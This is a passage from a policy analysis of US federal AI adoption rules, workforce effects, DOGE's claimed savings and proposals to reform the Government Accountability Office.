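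Exposure measures what AI might do to a job's tasks. Whether the job disappears also depends on how well the software works, what it costs, how much work is waiting and which tasks the law requires a person to do. An agency with a long backlog of claims might use AI to decide twice as many and keep every examiner. Federal employment records from 2019 to 2024 suggest that agencies with more exposed occupations shifted from routine administrative positions toward expert professional ones, though the records alone are not proof that AI was the cause.

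Federal workers may still lose jobs to AI. Nextgov's *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers* (2026), an opinion article, cites new federal labor data showing that occupations exposed to AI are already losing jobs across the economy. It warns that government employees could be among the most vulnerable because so many do analytical and administrative work. The forecast Lips asked agencies for would therefore be useful if they based it on trials of actual tools rather than on exposure scores.

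### The rules agencies work under

The Biden administration set the first detailed rules for agencies' use of AI in March 2024, in Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which tells agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach." Lawfare describes the change as a move from government "with" AI to government "by" AI. Biden's policy let agencies experiment as long as they followed set safeguards. The new policy keeps some of those safeguards and makes using AI the default.

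M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. M-25-21 merges them into high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on either. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Once it is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep a person accountable for its results and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although chief AI officers can grant waivers. M-25-21 dropped some earlier protections, including specific requirements to look for discrimination and to let people opt out in favor of a human decision where practical.

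These safeguards limit how many positions an agency can automate. An agency that uses AI to decide benefits claims still needs trained people to oversee the decisions and hear appeals. The definition of high-impact AI could also matter for regulatory review. A tool is probably not high-impact if lawyers check each of its suggestions, but the case for calling it high-impact would be much stronger if officials repealed safety rules mainly because the tool had listed them.

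Each agency must also publish an AI use-case inventory every year. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses, of which 445, or about 12 percent, are high-impact. OMB's first combined list for 2024, from December of that year, had just over 1,700 uses, and late additions brought it to about 2,100. The 2025 total is more than double the original 2024 count and about 70 percent higher than the updated one. The high-impact figures are harder to compare because the definition changed between the two years.

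A count of AI uses is a poor measure of benefit because it can give a chatbot that a few dozen people try the same weight as a system that screens millions of payments. Agencies also list projects they are still developing, and one agency may report as a single use what another reports as five. Some of the growth in the count may reflect better reporting. To judge the benefit, Congress would need to know how many people use each tool and how the cost, speed and accuracy of the work have changed since the agency introduced it.

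Lips does not appear to have written about the OMB memos or the inventories. His 2026 executive summary mentions neither, and neither the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q1 2026* (2026) nor the National Security Institute at George Mason University lists a title of his about them. The omission is surprising, because the inventories already give Congress a starting point for the oversight he favors.

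### Skills, and the effect of DOGE's cuts

Agencies need people who can choose a tool, connect it to old systems and notice when it is wrong. The Partnership for Public Service, in *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026), says the government's growing use of AI is built on "a foundation of sand" because agencies have too little technical talent and outdated systems. The partnership is a nonprofit that trains federal leaders in AI, so it has a stake in how agencies address the talent shortage, but supporters of the administration have identified similar problems.

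Brookings sees the obstacles to federal AI adoption as a shortage of skills, a concentration of AI use in relatively few agencies and a culture that discourages risk. It says DOGE worsened the skills shortage and the aversion to risk. The administration closed 18F, a team inside the General Services Administration that built digital services for other agencies, and housed DOGE in the US Digital Service. According to Brookings, these changes stopped projects that could have improved public services, including a free system for filing taxes directly with the government, and the wider staff cuts removed people who worked on AI adoption.

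The damage to the culture is harder to measure. Agencies need employees to tell them which parts of their work are repetitive, but employees have good reason to keep quiet if they expect that they or a colleague would lose a job as a result. Lips's proposed order would run into this problem because it includes a forecast of staff reductions. Government Executive (2026) published a commentary arguing that managers were struggling to introduce AI after the cuts because employees had become so disengaged.

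However, the number of AI uses reported in the inventories rose by about 70 percent in the year of the deepest cuts, so DOGE did not stop agencies from adopting AI. Adoption might have been faster without the cuts, and adding a commercial chatbot to an inventory takes far less expertise than rebuilding a benefits system. The results may also vary widely between agencies, as Desouza (2026) warns in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. The evidence for harm is strongest where DOGE closed a team or ended a project, and weaker for the government as a whole.

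Lips does not seem to have answered the Brookings argument. In his June 2025 testimony, he welcomed the efficiency drive but did not discuss AI or the skills agencies would need to use it. In his 2026 summary, he asks Congress to make civil servants more accountable for their performance, which would not by itself give agencies more engineers.

Kupor sees no conflict between a smaller workforce and more AI. He planned to cut about 1,000 people from the personnel office, a third of its staff, and named AI adoption across government as one of his three main goals. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, agrees that the government cannot attract enough AI talent but blames slow and rigid hiring rules. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends higher pay for technical staff and more hiring outside the ordinary competitive process.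 Those changes would fit easily into Lips's program, since a few hundred well-paid engineers would cost very little compared with a $360 billion payroll.

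## Checking whether modernization saves money and improves service

New systems and well-paid engineers cost money right away, and any benefit comes later. Lips would rely mainly on GAO to find out whether modernization produces that benefit. He wants GAO to give each recommendation a deadline and an estimated saving, and he wants congressional committees to hold yearly hearings on the recommendations still open. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, would check GAO's figures.

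Lips argues for deadlines partly because agencies are slow to act on GAO's recommendations. In his 2023 testimony, he said that agencies had carried out 77 percent of them within four years, but only half of those from fiscal year 2018 within two. Recommendations still open after four years are less likely to be carried out. Deloitte consultants had proposed target dates in 2015, after studying 26 years of GAO reports, on the theory that a public date would make agencies act faster. That is plausible, but GAO cannot punish an agency that misses a deadline, so deadlines would matter only if a congressional committee followed up on them. Lips suggested that Congress could also use the appropriations process to give agencies a reason to act.

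Lips has a precedent for making GAO report on savings. In 2010 the Senate voted 94–0 for an amendment by Tom Coburn, Lips's future boss, that required GAO to report each year on programs that duplicate each other. Coburn's former staff told Lips that GAO had not wanted the job, and Lips told the subcommittee that GAO's auditors "need to be pushed sometimes to deliver what Congress wants." By May 2026, GAO estimated that the work had produced about $774 billion in benefits since 2011.

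Lips (2026), in *Increasing GAO’s Return on Investment and Achieving Fiscal Savings*, gave House appropriators the wording for five instructions to attach to the bill that funds GAO:

- CBO would review GAO's savings method every year and estimate how the most important open recommendations would affect the budget.
- GAO would name the reports Congress should stop requiring, since 95 percent of its work comes from congressional mandates and requests.
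- GAO would recommend funds to cancel.
- GAO would work with states on preventing fraud.
- GAO would try out "results audits," which compare what a program achieved with what Congress intended.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Achieving Fiscal Savings at GAO* (2026) gave Senate appropriators nearly the same list in May. The audits of results get the least attention but may be the most useful for technology. An auditor looking at the veterans' health records system could check whether patients now get appointments sooner, which an estimate of savings would not show.

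### Do Not Pay, step by step

Technology improves performance in stages. An agency first gets a better system or better data, and its staff then make fewer mistakes or decide cases faster. Only after that can the agency spend less or the public get better service. Sometimes neither happens, as with the mainframe project that was finished but saved no money.

An agency using the Treasury's Do Not Pay service sends it a list of the people and companies the agency is about to pay. The service compares the list with government records, including records of deaths, unpaid federal debts and companies barred from federal contracts, and returns possible matches. Someone at the agency then has to confirm that the match is the right person or company and that the payment is improper. The government saves money only if the agency stops a payment it would otherwise have made. If the match is wrong, someone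 entitled to the money has to wait for it.

Better data has saved money. For years the Treasury could not use the Social Security Administration's full file of death records, until Congress gave it temporary access. In January 2025 the Treasury reported that the file had helped it prevent or recover $31 million in five months, and it projected $215 million over three years. The projection averages about $72 million a year, and achieving it mostly requires changing who may see a database. That yearly amount is only about 0.05 percent of the $135 billion in overpayments that agencies reported for 2024, because few overpayments go to dead people.

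Other data checks could save more. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) cites a system, required by a 2025 law, that will use Social Security numbers to find people enrolled in health programs in more than one state. Its forecast savings are $17 billion over ten years.

Lips gives evidence for the size of the problem and for the savings GAO has recorded, but very little for the stages in between. In his June 2025 testimony, he said that Trump's payment orders could substantially reduce fraud and improper payments, but he cited no results from Do Not Pay. He gives even less evidence on service. In his five instructions to appropriators, he does not call for agencies to report waiting times or error rates, although audits of results could cover both.

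### What the big figures count

In the same testimony, Lips used three estimates to support his claim that better management could save hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Figure | What it counts | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|
| $233 billion to $521 billion a year | Money the government loses to fraud | GAO ran a simulation on fraud data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 |
| $162 billion in 2024 | Improper payments | Agencies reviewed samples of payments in their riskier programs and projected the results |
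| $106 billion to $208 billion in total | Future benefits from carrying out GAO's open recommendations | GAO ran a simulation on the benefits of past recommendations |

The three figures can't meaningfully be added into one total, which would be $891 billion using the highest estimates, or about half the 2024 deficit. A fraudulent claim found in an agency's sample counts as both fraud and an improper payment. If an open GAO recommendation would have prevented it, the third figure may include the same money too. Other items appear in only one estimate. A legitimate payment with a missing form is improper but not fraud, and a well-hidden fraud may never show up in an agency's sample. The first two figures are also annual losses, while the third is a total that would accumulate over several years.

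The government also could not recover all of the money in any single estimate. The fraud data include the pandemic, when agencies paid emergency aid quickly with few checks. Improper payments have already fallen from $247 billion in 2022, largely because pandemic programs ended.

GAO has since raised its estimate of the financial benefits from open recommendations to between $132 billion and $251 billion. GAO's *Potential Financial Benefits* explains the method. GAO cannot estimate the value of each of its 5,767 open recommendations, so it uses the results of more than 38,000 closed ones to simulate the total 10,000 times, then reports the middle 80 percent of those totals. Most recommendations never produce a measurable saving. According to MeriTalk, the 2024 range would come from only about 4 percent of the recommendations open at the time.

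Lips would prefer a list, because Congress cannot act on a simulation. That request is reasonable, and GAO has partly met it by identifying 24 recommendations that could each be worth $1 billion or more. Lips also argued in 2023 that the simulation's range was too low, since CBO valued a single Medicare recommendation at $141 billion. GAO responds that the two methods are not comparable. CBO's estimate, now $156.9 billion, covers ten years, while GAO counts no more than five years of any benefit. But even half of CBO's figure would be more than two-fifths of the simulation's median of $185 billion, so Lips's objection has some merit.

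Little of this money depends on replacing computers. GAO's May 2026 report describes ten of the largest opportunities, which include Medicare prices, nuclear waste, retirement accounts and Navy shipbuilding. None is a computer modernization project. Two depend mainly on checking data. One would verify the incomes of student loan borrowers, and the other would remove ineligible relatives from federal employees' health plans. Together they would save at least $300 million a year. GAO has also asked Congress to require IT modernization plans from major agencies, as MeriTalk reported, but mainly to prevent failures, security weaknesses and disruptions.

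The same GAO report has a better estimate of what deadlines and hearings could achieve. If the share of recommendations carried out each year rose by 10 percentage points, GAO's financial benefits could rise by $637 million to $11 billion. The top of that range is about 0.6 percent of the $1.9 trillion deficit projected for 2026, but it would be a very large gain for the effort of holding a few hearings.

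### GAO's return on its budget

GAO claims a financial benefit when an agency or Congress acts on its work and the government saves money or collects more. It calculates its return by dividing the total benefits by its own budget. That return averaged $116 per dollar over the past ten years and $79 over the past five, and it was $68 in fiscal year 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) calls the decline disappointing and criticizes GAO's "halfhearted" response to earlier reforms.

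The two averages imply a return of roughly $150 per dollar in the first five years of the decade, but the result depends heavily on which years are included. Dodaro (2025), in *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*, reported an average of $123 for the six years through 2024. That fits the five-year figure only if the return averaged about $200 in 2019 and 2020. A few very large savings can raise the average sharply, and when they drop out it falls even if the auditors are working just as well as before. The decline from $76 in 2024 to $68 in 2025 is real but much smaller.

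It is also hard to say how much credit GAO deserves. GAO cites new limits on the taxes states use to fund their share of Medicaid as an example of its influence in 2025. The limits should save the federal government $191 billion over a decade, but Congress had its own reasons for passing them, and a state that loses the money may not consider the change more efficient.

These problems strengthen Lips's case for an outside review. CBO has the right skills for one, but it usually works from the text of a bill, and many GAO recommendations are only for better management. It would cost less for GAO to publish its data. In *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition*, Lips (2026) asked GAO to release its return estimates in full and to restore a downloadable file of all open recommendations. Users can now get the list only one agency at a time.

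### What DOGE saved

When Lips endorsed DOGE's work in June 2025, he quoted an estimate of $180 billion in savings but did not say whether he had checked it. DOGE eventually claimed $215 billion. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined only the $110 billion that DOGE attributed to canceled contracts, grants and leases on its website. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the other $105 billion came from categories such as staff cuts and regulatory savings.

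GAO found that DOGE had not followed its own stated method for most of the contract savings. For 96 percent of the grant savings, DOGE had not published enough information to verify the method. DOGE claimed $113 million from leases, but the leases it listed added up to $53.5 million, and 108 of the 264 were already set to end before DOGE existed. The largest error GAO described was a claim of $1.7 billion from a Defense Health Agency contract for IT services at more than 700 military treatment facilities. Nobody had canceled or reduced that contract.

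Other checks found similar problems. A Politico analysis reported by Gizmodo put actual savings at about $1.4 billion of the $32.7 billion in claimed contract savings, or around 4 percent. The Washington Technology column *GAO to DOGE* (2026) followed one contract whose claimed savings fell from more than $1 billion to $200,000 after several corrections. Such gaps arise partly because a contract's maximum value can be far more than the agency would ever have spent.

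DOGE ended real contracts and grants, so it saved something, but there is no reliable total. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions. In his 2026 testimony to appropriators, Lips asked for an independent check of GAO's savings but did not return to DOGE's. GAO publishes far more about its methods than DOGE did, so if GAO's savings need an independent check, the savings claimed by any future White House efficiency drive should get one too.

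### Impoundments and bid protests

In their January 2026 report, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Lips and Soren Dayton also propose that GAO give up two of its duties. One is policing impoundment, which is when a president withholds money that Congress has appropriated. Under a 1974 law, GAO decides whether the president has broken the rules and can sue to have the money released. Lips and Dayton want Congress to take over enforcement of the law or create a faster procedure for enforcing it. The other duty is hearing bid protests, in which a company that lost a federal contract asks GAO to decide whether the agency awarded it fairly. An executive agency such as GSA would hear these protests instead.

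Lips worries that political fights put GAO's ordinary audits at risk. In *Congress should reform the Government Accountability Office, not gut it* (The Hill, 2025), he described how the House Appropriations Committee voted along party lines to cut GAO's budget by nearly half and stop it from acting on recent impoundments. OMB had also put conditions on its cooperation with GAO's reviews. Lips opposed the cut, arguing that GAO was "simply following the law" and that Republicans should change the law if they objected to it.

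Philip Joyce, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland, replied to the report in *A Strong GAO is Essential to Fiscal Responsibility*. He agrees with most of the report but argues that a watchdog doing its job will have some conflict with presidents. He writes that Congress needs an objective finding before it can defend its control of spending, and that moving bid protests to GSA would leave the executive branch investigating itself. He would keep GAO's findings and let members of Congress sue based on them, since courts have held that only GAO can sue now.

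Joyce is more convincing on bid protests. GSA would sometimes be judging its own contracts, so a software company trying to displace an established supplier would have good reason to distrust the result. Companies could still go to court, but that usually costs more. The proposal also seems to have come late, since it is missing from the December 2025 preview of the report, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century* (2025).

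The two sides are closer on impoundments, because both want Congress to be able to enforce the law itself. But if Congress took away GAO's power to sue before creating a replacement, a president could withhold money with less fear of a court case. Giving up its impoundment duty might not keep GAO out of politics either, because Lips also wants it to recommend each year which funds to cancel, and those recommendations would be among the most political things it could publish.

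### GAO's own use of AI

Lips told Congress in 2023 that GAO should upgrade its technology and move toward real-time auditing, which means checking transactions as they happen instead of months later. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, is more cautious. Staff must review and disclose any AI-generated material that informs an audit and be able to trace it to a source they can verify. GAO rates its progress as "developing" in four areas and "foundational," the lowest of three levels, in data and infrastructure. It has not yet created a process for tracking what its AI tools cost and achieve. Other agencies' inventories have the same gap, which makes them a poor guide to benefits.

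As of March 2026, GAO listed ten uses of AI, five of them in operation. One of the five finds laws that require GAO reports and highlights possible duplicates, which would help with Lips's request for a list of mandates to drop. None audits payments in real time. An early prototype looks for financial benefits that GAO could have claimed from past recommendations but did not. Claiming them could make GAO's records more complete, but it could also raise the reported return without saving taxpayers any more money, which is another reason for CBO to check the figures.

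### What Congress has adopted, and what may change in January

Congress has mostly adopted the parts of Lips's program that require reports. GAO now sends lawmakers a list of the recommendations they have left open, reports on improper payments every quarter, and estimates the total value of its open recommendations. House appropriators called for a pilot project in 2024, but Lips found no evidence of it 20 months later, and GAO told the foundation that it would start sometime in 2026. Congress does not yet appear to have ordered a CBO review or removed GAO's impoundment and bid-protest duties.

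A new comptroller general could set deadlines and publish more data without waiting for a law. Lips and Dayton wanted a nominee with support from both parties, but Krawzak (2026) reported in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that the legally required selection process collapsed in November 2026. Trump chose Eric Ueland, a deputy to OMB director Russ Vought, who has said that GAO "shouldn't exist." Bracken (2026) reported in *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* that Ueland promised to be impartial. The Project On Government Oversight (2026) warns in *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* that confirming him would endanger GAO's independence for 15 years. Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* that a Senate committee had approved the nomination by December 1 and that the full Senate could vote before the end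 of the year.

In January, the foundation had urged Republicans to fill the post before they could lose the Senate. They have since lost both the Senate and the House, and Democrats take control in January 2027. That should make Lips's annual hearings more likely. GAO officials testified 46 times in fiscal year 2025, down from 60 the year before and just over half their target. Joyce suspects that the majority did not want to draw attention to criticism of the administration. Two Democratic senators requested the review of DOGE's savings, and committees under Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena the records that GAO could not get.

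Passing laws will be harder, because most bills will still need Trump's signature. By February 2026, members of the current or previous Congress had introduced bills that would at least partly address 103 of GAO's 277 open recommendations to lawmakers. Like SAMOSA, any of those bills still pending will lapse in January.
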